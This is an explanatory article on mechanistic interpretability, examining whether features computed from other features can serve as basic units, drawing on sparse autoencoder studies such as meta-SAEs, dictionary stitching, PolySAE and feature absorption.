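# Can features computed from other features serve as basic units for interpreting and editing neural networks?

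## What a feature is, and what it means to compute one from others

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining the numbers and computations inside them. It is needed because designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training that determine how each layer does this. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the network holds at one layer for one position in its input, such as one word of a sentence. In the language model LLaMA-2-13B, an activation has 5,120 entries.

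Single entries of an activation, called neurons, are poor units for interpretation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French or a shape being blue, that a network represents, usually along a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. The field has not agreed on a much stricter definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were reluctant to commit to one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the word for single neurons, directions and the nodes of larger circuits, which have little in common except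 that a researcher can intervene on them.

Some properties are functions of others. A shape is a blue square if it is blue and it is a square, and knowing a city is enough to know its state. If a network represents both blue and square, it is unclear whether "blue square" is a third item in the explanation or only a name for the other two occurring together. It is also unclear whether someone editing the network would need to change one thing or two, or whether the edit is well defined at all.

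### Directions and the tools for finding them

The usual starting assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, on which an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. In symbols,

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation, each direction dᵢ is a vector of length one, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, zero when the feature is absent. Take a toy network whose activations have two entries, with blue along (1, 0) and square along (0, 1). A vivid blue square might give 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find two claims in the hypothesis: features combine by addition, and the intensity of a feature appears as the scale of its vector. It also comes in a weak version, about some concepts, and a strong one, about all of them.

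Only the step from features to activations is linear. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as Elhage and colleagues note. They also point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which is important for derived features. If "blue square" is counted as a feature with its own direction, an activation that seemed to involve interactions between features may be a plain sum.

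A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more than n features, so some of their directions overlap. The introductory example in *Toy Models of Superposition* has five features in two dimensions. Suppose their directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart. A feature active at strength 1 then also produces a reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, on each of its two absent neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero (the second step is called ReLU) removes these false readings and leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. But if two features with one direction between them are both active at strength 1, the middle direction reads 0.62 and the two real features read 0.19 each, so the same procedure keeps only the wrong one. Superposition therefore depends on sparse features, which are absent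 most of the time and so are rarely active together.

The simplest tool for finding a direction is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a chosen property from activations. For example, from a thousand activations labeled "mentions a city" or "does not", the probe learns a direction w and a threshold t, and it classifies an activation x as "mentions a city" when w · x > t. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only a correlation. The network may not use the information the probe detects.

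A probe also requires someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small second network that learns a dictionary, meaning a list of directions from which it can rebuild every activation using few non-zero strengths. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder turns the activation into strengths,

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them,

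x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b and bₑ are learned offsets, and the directions dᵢ are the columns of the decoder's own weight matrix. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength, as a substitute for the number of non-zero strengths, which has no gradient that training could use. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. For the activation (2, 1) above, an SAE with directions for blue, square and circle should ideally return strengths near 2, 1 and 0. Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on activations with 512 entries.

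An entry in such a dictionary is called a latent, because it may or may not match a feature that the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes this worry as underdetermination, meaning that SAE features are not the only way to decompose the same activity.

Unlike probes and SAEs, which read activations, edits change either the activations or the weights. An activation edit changes activations while the network runs, and its effect ends with that run. Steering replaces x with x + αd to strengthen the feature along d, ablation removes the component along d, and patching copies in a value from another run. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher copies an activation from the Italian run into the French one and checks whether the answer changes from Paris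 to Rome. This swap reveals nothing about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A weight edit changes the parameters themselves to alter one fact or behaviour, and it lasts across runs. For example, after a weight edit that changes France's capital to Lyon, every later prompt about the capital runs on the altered network.

### Basic and derived features

A derived feature is one whose value is a function of other features. A feature is basic in a given analysis if that analysis does not treat it as a function of other features. The basic features together make up the analysis's basis. This use of "basis" is looser than the mathematical one, because a dictionary may contain more directions than the space has dimensions.

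Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, used the words "basic" and "derived" in January 2024, in a discussion of whether language models represent the exclusive-or (XOR) of unrelated features. He expected basic features to be more salient than derived ones, meaning that activations vary more along their directions. He wrote "derived" rather than "XOR" because he thought some functions of other features might be better regarded as basic, for example if computing them is very useful to the model. One of his examples was truth. If a film review is followed by a claim that the review is positive or negative, the claim is false exactly when its sentiment differs from the review's, so truth is the negation of the XOR of the two sentiments. A network that constantly has to assess statements may nonetheless use truth as a basic feature.

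The fact that a feature can be computed from others therefore does not settle whether it is a basic unit. The computation can often go the other way too. If the basis consists of every coloured shape (blue square, blue circle, red square and so on), then blue is the derived feature, computed by summing all the blue entries. A feature is derived only relative to a chosen basis, and showing that the network uses that basis requires further evidence.

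Derived features also differ in the function that computes them. In the table, a and b are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, except in the first row, where they can be any size.

| Relation | Value of the derived feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b | total cholesterol, from its fractions |
| Conjunction | ab | blue square, from blue and square |
| Exclusive-or | a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one of the two holds | the text names Alice or contains "not", but not both |
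| Special case of a general kind | 1 only where the general feature is 1 | Siamese cat, as a kind of cat |
| Inference from stored facts | looked up, not calculated | Texas, from Dallas |

The bottom two rows fit the definition less neatly. "Cat" does not determine "Siamese cat", so one must either add the marks of the breed to the general feature or derive the general feature from the specific one. No arithmetic on "Dallas" alone produces "Texas". The network must have learned that connection and stored it in its weights, so a weight edit can break the connection while leaving both features intact.

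### Values left implicit and values written down

A derived value can be available from an activation without being represented separately. In a version of the toy network where blue (a) and square (b) are each either 0 or 1, the activation is (a, b). A later layer can read the sum a + b by taking the dot product with (1, 1). The conjunction is available in a weaker sense. The sum exceeds 1.5 only for blue squares, so a linear probe for "blue square" will score perfectly even if the network has never computed the conjunction. But a linear probe can find the exclusive-or only if the network has done further computation, because no straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

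To compute the conjunction, a network might use one neuron that outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 for a blue square and 0 otherwise, and write the result along a third direction. The activation for a blue square is then (1, 1, 1), instead of the (1, 1, 0) it would be if the network left the conjunction implicit. The third entry also makes it possible to read off the exclusive-or, as the first entry plus the second minus twice the third.

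A probe for blue squares gives similar results on the two networks, but they respond differently to edits. In the first, the only way to add "blue square" is to add blue, square, or both. In the second, an edit along the third direction alone can change a blue circle's activation from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1), where the entry for "blue square" is on but the entry for "square" is off. No input produces this activation. The edit's effect depends on which of the three entries the later layers use, and the geometry of the activations does not determine that. A value with its own direction may not be used at all, which is part of why the XOR experiments puzzled the people who ran them.

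### Three tests of a primitive unit

Whether a feature computed from others can serve as a basic unit depends on what the unit is for. The literature often uses the same few words ("atomic", "fundamental", "true") for three different properties, so it helps to distinguish them.

A primitive unit, which in a dictionary would be a latent, might be one that does not split into others. *MetaSAEs* (2026) calls a latent atomic if it represents a single semantic feature rather than a blend of several. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests whether latents split by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first instead of on activations. A latent splits if a few of the meta-SAE's directions add up to its decoder direction. The result depends on the meta-SAE's dictionary, and a larger dictionary might split a latent that a smaller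 one does not.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical definition for features that take up several dimensions. A feature is a function f that assigns a vector to each input on which the feature is active. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits this vector into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. The first is that the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example. The second is that their joint distribution is a mixture of two distributions that never overlap, one of which is confined to fewer dimensions. An example is a feature with a separate direction for each breed of dog, where one breed's presence rules out the rest. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

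The position of a clock's hand, recorded as a point on a circle, is irreducible in this sense. However the axes are rotated, the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the two are not independent. A straight line also meets the circle in at most two points, so no appreciable share of the positions lies in one dimension. Real data rarely satisfy such conditions exactly (the latitudes and longitudes of places on land, for example, are not strictly independent), so Engels and colleagues use two scores instead. The first is the smallest mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, between a and b over all rotations. The second is the largest share of active cases that a single projection of the feature brings close to zero. A one-dimensional feature counts as irreducible automatically because it has no lower-dimensional parts, so this definition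 cannot settle whether a single "blue square" direction is a blend, and the meta-SAE is used for that question.

Later layers might also use a unit as a single quantity. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* draws on this idea to distinguish features of the activations, which help describe how activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. For a derived feature, the requirement is that later layers depend on the parts only through the derived value. If the feature is a sum, for example, parts of 3 and 1 give the same total as parts of 1 and 3, so swapping one pair for the other should change nothing downstream. A probe cannot establish this, for the reason Sharkey and colleagues give, so one has to inspect the later weights or intervene. The requirement may also hold for some later computations and not others, since one part of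 a later layer may use the total while another uses the individual values.

The remaining property concerns editing: setting a feature to a given value should determine what the network does next. Bricken and colleagues similarly say that a good decomposition lets researchers change behaviour predictably by changing feature values, with effects that match the description of when the feature is active. Derived features make this requirement harder to meet because a new value for the whole can leave the values of the parts undetermined. For example, a proposal to lower total cholesterol doesn't specify which fraction should go down.

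A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. A "blue square" latent fails the first test if it splits into blue and square, but it still passes the second if a later layer uses the latent's direction and ignores the other two. The clock hand passes the first test because it does not split, but it may fail the second, since a later layer that computes only whether the hand is in the upper half of the dial uses just one coordinate. Engels and colleagues concede that their definitions are purely statistical and do not rest on interventions, so irreducibility alone cannot rule out a case like this. Successful edits can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how patching along a subspace (a direction, or a few directions together) can have exactly the intended effect on a model's output even though the model does not ordinarily store the information there.

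## Coloured shapes and the Einstein latent: dictionaries that store combinations

The sparsity penalty partly determines whether an SAE learns a latent for "blue square". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* illustrates this with three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). One possible dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two for every input. Another has nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and uses only one for every input. If every colour and shape has the same strength, both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training favours the nine-latent dictionary because its sparsity penalty is lower.

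### Why sparsity favours combinations

Suppose the directions for colours and shapes have length one and lie at right angles to each other, and suppose each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation for a blue square is then

x = d_blue + d_square

The dictionary of six rebuilds x with two strengths of 1, for a total of 2. The dictionary of nine has a latent along (d_blue + d_square)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives the direction a length of one. This latent alone rebuilds x with a strength of √2, about 1.41, so it lowers the penalty on every blue square by about 0.59λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. Bricken and colleagues held every direction at length one because an SAE could otherwise shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller.

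Latents for combinations can reduce the total strength needed even when the strengths of the combined features vary. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, a "blue square" latent alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.125, which it reaches at strength 1.06. A dictionary that also has a "blue" latent can rebuild the activation exactly, with strengths of 0.71 for "blue square" and 0.5 for "blue". The total is 1.21, compared with 1.5 for separate blue and square latents.

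Representing a hundred colours and a hundred shapes takes 200 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 10,000 if each combination does. A small dictionary has no room for most of these combinations, so combined latents are likely to appear mainly in large dictionaries and mainly for common combinations.

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, made the general argument that this kind of penalty could lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of individual features, and might leave some rarer features with no latent at all. The argument also applies to some newer SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and set the rest to zero, because a combined latent frees up a place for something else. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studies SAEs that apply such a limit on average across a batch of inputs. If the limit is too low, the SAE mixes correlated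 features to improve its reconstruction. A limit that is too high leads to other solutions that also mix features. According to the paper, most SAEs in common use have a limit that is too low.

### A toy network with four known features

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested Till's argument on a network whose features they had chosen. The four input features formed two sets, x₁ and x₂ (like two colours) and y₁ and y₂ (like two shapes). Every input contained one feature from each set, and the four possible pairs were equally common. The network had to compress the four feature values into two numbers and then recover the original four.

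It did this by storing x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one line, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. If x₁ points east, x₂ west, y₁ north and y₂ south, then the pair of x₁ and y₁ points somewhere between east and north. An SAE that finds the four features should learn the compass points, while one that finds the pairs should learn the diagonals.

In the first dataset, the two features in a pair always had equal strength. All five SAEs trained at one setting learned pairs, and only one found any of the original features. The SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly in the second dataset, where the two strengths varied independently, although this should have made the pairs less prominent. In the third, 75% of inputs showed a single feature on its own. More of the SAEs found the original features, but no choice of learning rate or penalty made them do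 so reliably.

In the comments under the post, one reader objected that the SAE's training data contain no information about which directions the experimenters had called features, so an SAE that learned four directions rotated from the intended ones had arguably succeeded. Another reader, Lawrence, thought the problem was worse. Because the paired strengths in the first dataset are always equal, every activation lies exactly on a diagonal. The four diagonals therefore describe the data better, and they also reduce the total strength from 2A to √2A for a pair in which each feature has strength A.

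Evan Anders accepted this. He replied that the actual features in the first dataset were not the ones he had intended, so the SAE "isn't really learning 'composed features.'" He wished he had gone straight to the second dataset and doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the question.

Lawrence made a similar objection to the second dataset, arguing that its principal directions of variation are also the diagonals. This isn't quite right, because points spread evenly over a square vary equally in every direction, but his conclusion about the penalty holds. If a and b are the two strengths, the penalty is a + b for the compass points and √2 times the larger of a and b for the diagonals. When both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these penalties average 1 and 0.94 respectively. So the second dataset does support Till's argument, by a margin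 of about 6%.

In the third dataset, by contrast, 75% of inputs show a lone feature. A lone feature of strength a adds a to the sparsity penalty if it has its own latent, but √2a if the SAE must build it from two diagonals. The average penalty is about 0.63 for the compass points and 0.77 for the diagonals, so an SAE with four latents that still learns the diagonals has failed to minimise its own loss. Till noted in the comments that many of the SAEs had missed the best solution even on the first dataset, and he suspected that such tiny networks get stuck in local minima. The 75% result is poor evidence for the sparsity argument, which predicts the opposite, even though it sounds like the most damaging result for SAEs.

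If an SAE learns pairs in the toy network, one can still recover x₁ by averaging the two pairs that contain it, since y₁ and y₂ cancel out. Anders doubted that recovery would be this easy in language models. If an SAE learns "the word *the* in context A", "*the* in context B" and "*the* in context C", there may be no simple way to recover a feature for *the*. But Anders and colleagues expected the problem to fade in larger sets, because each pair becomes rare compared with its parts.

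### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find the true features of a language model. Nobody has a list of those features to check a dictionary against, so Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested the conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries with each other. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. They used eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and two SAEs on a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 2B.

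Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
2. Label the latent "novel" if its highest similarity is below 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. (For Gemma the threshold is 0.4.)
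3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time, and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles. Then swap whole linked groups, taking out the smaller SAE's latents and putting in the larger SAE's.

The swap in step 4 is necessary because adding a reconstruction latent on its own would represent the same information twice.

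Adding novel latents reduced the error on average, so the smaller SAEs had been missing information. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, which has 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it, and when the phrase appears, the smaller SAE's error rises about twice as much as the larger one's. Swapping groups of reconstruction latents reduced the error further and lowered the average number of active latents.

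Some latents in the larger SAEs were linked to several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square" in a smaller dictionary. If the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles and contribute equally, the combined latent has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or 0.707, to each, just over the threshold of 0.7. A latent that combined three such parts equally would have a similarity of only 0.58 to each, and step 2 would label it novel. The threshold is sensible on average, because Leask and colleagues found that adding latents below it tended to improve reconstruction. But some of the "novel" latents may be combinations of more than two parts, so the count of 657 should be treated as approximate.

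### Taking the Einstein latent apart

The second method, the meta-SAE, tests for combinations directly. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 "meta-latents" on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It explained 55.47% of the variance in those directions, using an average of about four active meta-latents per latent.

To check whether the decompositions made sense, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe each latent from the texts that activated it, and each meta-latent from the latents that used it. They then gave the model the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to choose that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the decompositions are meaningful, although a description doesn't have to be very precise to distinguish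 the Einstein latent from four random ones.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. As an equation,

d_Einstein ≈ c₁m_science + c₂m_famous + c₃m_space + c₄m_German + c₅m_electricity + c₆m_E

where each m is a meta-latent's direction and each c is its strength. The list mixes facts about the man with a fact about how his name is spelled. The latent for rugby similarly includes words starting with R and references to Ireland, and the one for the Android operating system includes Californian cities along with mobile phones and operating systems.

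Anything blue and square is a blue square, but a person can be a famous German scientist without being Einstein. Max Planck, for example, fits nearly everything on the list except the capital E. These properties follow from the person being Einstein, but together they don't determine that it is him. In the terms used for cats and Siamese cats, it would be more natural to derive "scientist" from "Einstein" and other such latents than to derive "Einstein" from "scientist".

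Leask and colleagues also found that meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a small SAE and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the meta-SAE, trained on decoder directions, learned much the same coarse units as an SAE trained on activations.

### The part the meta-SAE leaves out

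The other 45% of the variance is left unexplained. For a direction of length one that is explained about as well as the average, the missing part is nearly as long as the rebuilt part, at roughly 0.67 compared with 0.74.

The 55% clearly reflects some real structure, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only around 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activation space. The missing 45% is harder to interpret. It may be noise from training the original SAE, shared structure that a larger meta-SAE or one with more active meta-latents would capture, or something specific to each latent, such as whatever separates Einstein from Planck. We can't distinguish between these explanations using an average over 49,152 directions, and the latents would be mere combinations only in the second case.

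The toy network with blue and square shows why the part that a meta-SAE fails to reconstruct matters. If the network leaves the conjunction implicit, the combined latent points along (1, 1, 0)/√2, and a meta-SAE with directions for blue and square reconstructs it completely. If the network gives the conjunction its own direction, the latent points along (1, 1, 1)/√3, and the same meta-SAE reconstructs only two thirds of its squared length. It would still split "blue square" into blue and square, but the missing third would be the conjunction, the feature that the network computed.

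Splitting a decoder direction is not enough to show that the network splits the concept, because decoder directions don't show how the network produces an activation or what later layers do with it. A network might treat Einstein as one item and still place his direction near those of other scientists, because similar words are likely to follow. Activations alone are also not enough to show which features a model uses. A meta-latent is not necessarily more fundamental than a latent, since both come from the same kind of training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic setup where the features were known.

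The result counts against treating an SAE's list of latents as the one correct list. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, takes it as a sign that the features SAEs learn can be somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers try dictionaries of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They studied only two language models and did not include the very large SAEs that other groups have trained.

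### Training against decomposable latents

If combined latents come from the training objective, one response is to change the objective. Matthew Levinson does this in *MetaSAEs* by training an SAE and a meta-SAE together. The meta-SAE keeps learning to rebuild the SAE's decoder directions, and the SAE pays a penalty for each direction that is easy to rebuild. For a direction d and its reconstruction d̂, the penalty is

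p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖²/σ²)

where σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. With σ² = 1 and a direction of length one, p is 1 if the meta-SAE rebuilds the direction perfectly, about 0.64 if it misses 45% of the squared length, and 0.37 if it rebuilds nothing. The SAE's loss includes the average of p over all latents, multiplied by a weight. Training alternates between ten steps for the SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps for the meta-SAE.

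Levinson tried nine settings of the penalty on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. He compared each with an ordinary SAE, and these are the results for the best setting:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between pairs of latents being active | baseline | 7.5% lower |
| Interpretability score, from −1 to 1 | 0.230 | 0.248 |
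| Reconstruction error | baseline | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The interpretability score measures how well a second language model can use a description of a latent to tell real examples of the latent's activity from altered ones. The gains are statistically clear but small, with only 51.6% of latents scoring higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. At the highest penalty weight, correlations between latents rose by about 3% and reconstruction error rose by 13 to 20%, which contradicts Levinson's claim that the effect grows steadily with the weight. He suggests that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even when the data have a shared structure. Results on Gemma 2 9B were in the same direction as the best GPT-2 result, but the Gemma SAEs had not finished training.

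The examples in *MetaSAEs* also involve a different kind of blend. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", and joint training produced separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". It also separated baked cookies from browser cookies. In these cases the original latent is active for either sense, and the senses rarely occur together, whereas the parts of "blue square" and "Einstein" are present at the same time. Separating two meanings of a word is useful, particularly for steering, but it is not evidence that the penalty removes combinations. Levinson allows that "Einstein" may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

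A simpler measure of combination has a similar problem. *C²R* (2026) proposes another change to SAE training and assesses it partly by the average of each latent's highest cosine similarity to another latent. The changed method scores better on this measure than the methods it is compared with, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The measure can detect some combinations. For example, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a similarity of 0.5, while blue, square and circle all have a similarity of 0 to each other. But it gives the same score to the compass points and the diagonals in the toy network, because both are sets of directions at right angles or opposite each other. Anders and colleagues tried adding a penalty on cosine similarity, which Till had proposed, but for the same reason it did not help their SAEs find the original features.

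### Adding products to the dictionary

Another option is to let the decoder represent a combination as a function of its parts. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual SAE encoder but add products of strengths to the decoder:

x̂ = b + (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) + (f₁f₂d₁₂ + f₁f₃d₁₃ + …) + …

Here d₁₂ is a direction that contributes only when latents 1 and 2 are both active, and the final dots stand for products of three strengths. The toy network that stores its conjunction fits this form. Its activation for a blue square, (1, 1, 1), is the sum of the blue direction, the square direction and a product term along the third axis. An ordinary SAE would need another latent for the product term. With 16,384 latents there are over 130 million possible pairs, so PolySAE builds all the pair directions from a small shared set, typically 64, instead of learning each one separately.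 This adds about 3% to the number of parameters for GPT-2 Small.

The main example is Starbucks. An ordinary SAE must either give Starbucks its own latent, so that the dictionary no longer shows any connection with stars or coffee, or use "star" and "coffee" together, as it would for a text that merely mentions both. In PolySAE, a latent for "star" and a latent for "coffee" or "tea" have a strong product term, and Koromilas and colleagues found both latents active at the word "Starbucks" in a text about beer and espresso. Another strong pair combines "genetic" with "mod", as in "genetically-modified".

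The product term lets "star" and "coffee" have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, but it doesn't fully remove the ambiguity. It contributes whenever both latents are active, whatever the reason. If two inputs gave these and all other latents the same strengths, PolySAE would rebuild the same activation for both.

Across four language models, PolySAE's reconstruction error was close to that of ordinary SAEs. Classifiers using a single latent did about 8% better on average with PolySAE at tasks such as identifying a text's language or a review's sentiment. The evidence about the products is more mixed. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs for how well the combination matched the meaning of its parts, and 12% scored above 0.9, which gives more than 8,000 plausible combinations.

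Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil", for example, led the model to complete a prompt about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. But these edits added only the two ordinary directions, d₁ + d₂, and left out the product direction d₁₂. The results suggest that PolySAE learns better directions for the individual concepts, but they don't test whether the network uses the product as a unit.

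### Predicting a combination from its parts

A dictionary of separate parts is useful for explanation only if those parts can be identified in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies inputs that combine familiar concepts in new ways, such as a blue square given to an SAE trained on blue circles and red squares. In its illustrative case, an SAE fails to recover the underlying concepts, while sparse coding recovers them up to a scaling factor. Sparse coding searches separately for the few feature strengths that best fit each activation, whereas an SAE computes the strengths in one pass through a fixed encoder. This suggests that some failures to find the parts may come from the encoder.

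Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, ran a similar test on language models. They compared the latents active for "shovel" with those active for "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents stand for separate concepts, adding "yellow" should add some latents without removing the old ones. This held in a synthetic setup with 70 known features, where, for SAEs with wide enough dictionaries, the latents for two features together were close to the union of the latents for each alone.

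It did not hold for real models. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences with up to five adjectives before a noun, all in the sentence "This is a …", and looked only at the latents active on the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents were no longer active once it had adjectives. The losses grew with the number of adjectives, and often with layer depth.

A dictionary of combinations would produce such losses, since "yellow shovel" could replace "shovel". A related explanation is absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one. But Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, and judged that absorption could not be the main cause. They also thought that interference between overlapping directions was too small to explain the losses.

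Some of the missing information was present elsewhere in the network, since about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun itself, around 80% of these latents had encoder outputs near zero before the step that removes small and negative values, and few had strongly negative outputs. The network seems to have stopped representing them strongly at that point, rather than suppressing them. This may be reasonable, because a language model has to predict the next word and may need different information after "yellow shovel" than after "shovel". The test also ignores how strongly a latent was active, so losing a barely active latent counts as much as losing a strongly active one. Still, the results make it hard to read the active latents as a list of independent properties that one can add to without changing the rest.

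Even if the latents for a combination matched those for its parts, their effects on the model might not add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) sets out a way to measure whether the effect of removing two latents equals the sum of the effects of removing each one. For a given prompt, one chooses several latents, removes the contributions of different subsets while leaving the rest of the activation alone, and records how the model's output changes. A linear decoder doesn't guarantee that the effects will add. In the toy network, removing blue from a blue square lowers the output of the conjunction neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), by 1, and so does removing square. Removing both also lowers it by 1, not by 2.

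## Words beginning with A: general features and their special cases

Blue and square can each occur without the other, but some features occur only with another. The word "short" always starts with S, so in a network that represents both the word and its first letter, the child feature "short" never appears without its parent, "starts with S". A dictionary with a latent for every English word could omit latents for first letters, because each word determines its first letter. "Starts with S" would then be a feature derived from the word latents.

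As a dictionary grows, a parent feature can undergo splitting or absorption. In feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a single latent in a smaller one. For example, one SAE for Gemma 2 2B has separate latents for words starting with a lower-case "l" and with a capital "L". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) consider this fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to find and anyone who wants a "starts with L" feature can use the two together. They are more worried about what they named feature absorption, in which the general latent survives but is inactive on some of the words it seems to cover, because latents for those particular words represent the first letter instead.

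### The missing word

First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished one for a word such as "dog", and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on these activations. Then they searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of open SAEs, for the latent that best matched each probe.

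No SAE's latents did as well as the probes. One latent at layer 3 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it activates on with the share of its activations that are on S-words, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't activate on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. A latent for variants of "short" activates instead.

The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. After the researchers removed the latent's component along the probe direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the later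 layers seem to read the letter from the S direction, whichever latent supplies it. For this task, the model uses "starts with S" as a single quantity, even though no single latent tracks it.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for whatever is specific to "short", both of length one and at right angles. An ordinary S-word has the activation p, and "short" has p + c. The obvious dictionary has one latent for p and one for c, with a total strength of 2 on "short". Chanin and colleagues compare it with a family of alternatives, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

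| Latent | Strength on activation x | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | ReLU((p − δc) · x) | p |
| Child | ReLU(c · x) | c + δp |

On "short" the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is exact for every δ. The total strength is 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at δ = 1, when the parent latent is inactive on "short".

This calculation lets the child's direction become longer than one. If every direction must have length one, the total on "short" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Absorption saves as much as adding a "blue square" latent to the dictionary, but it needs only the two latents that the obvious solution already has.

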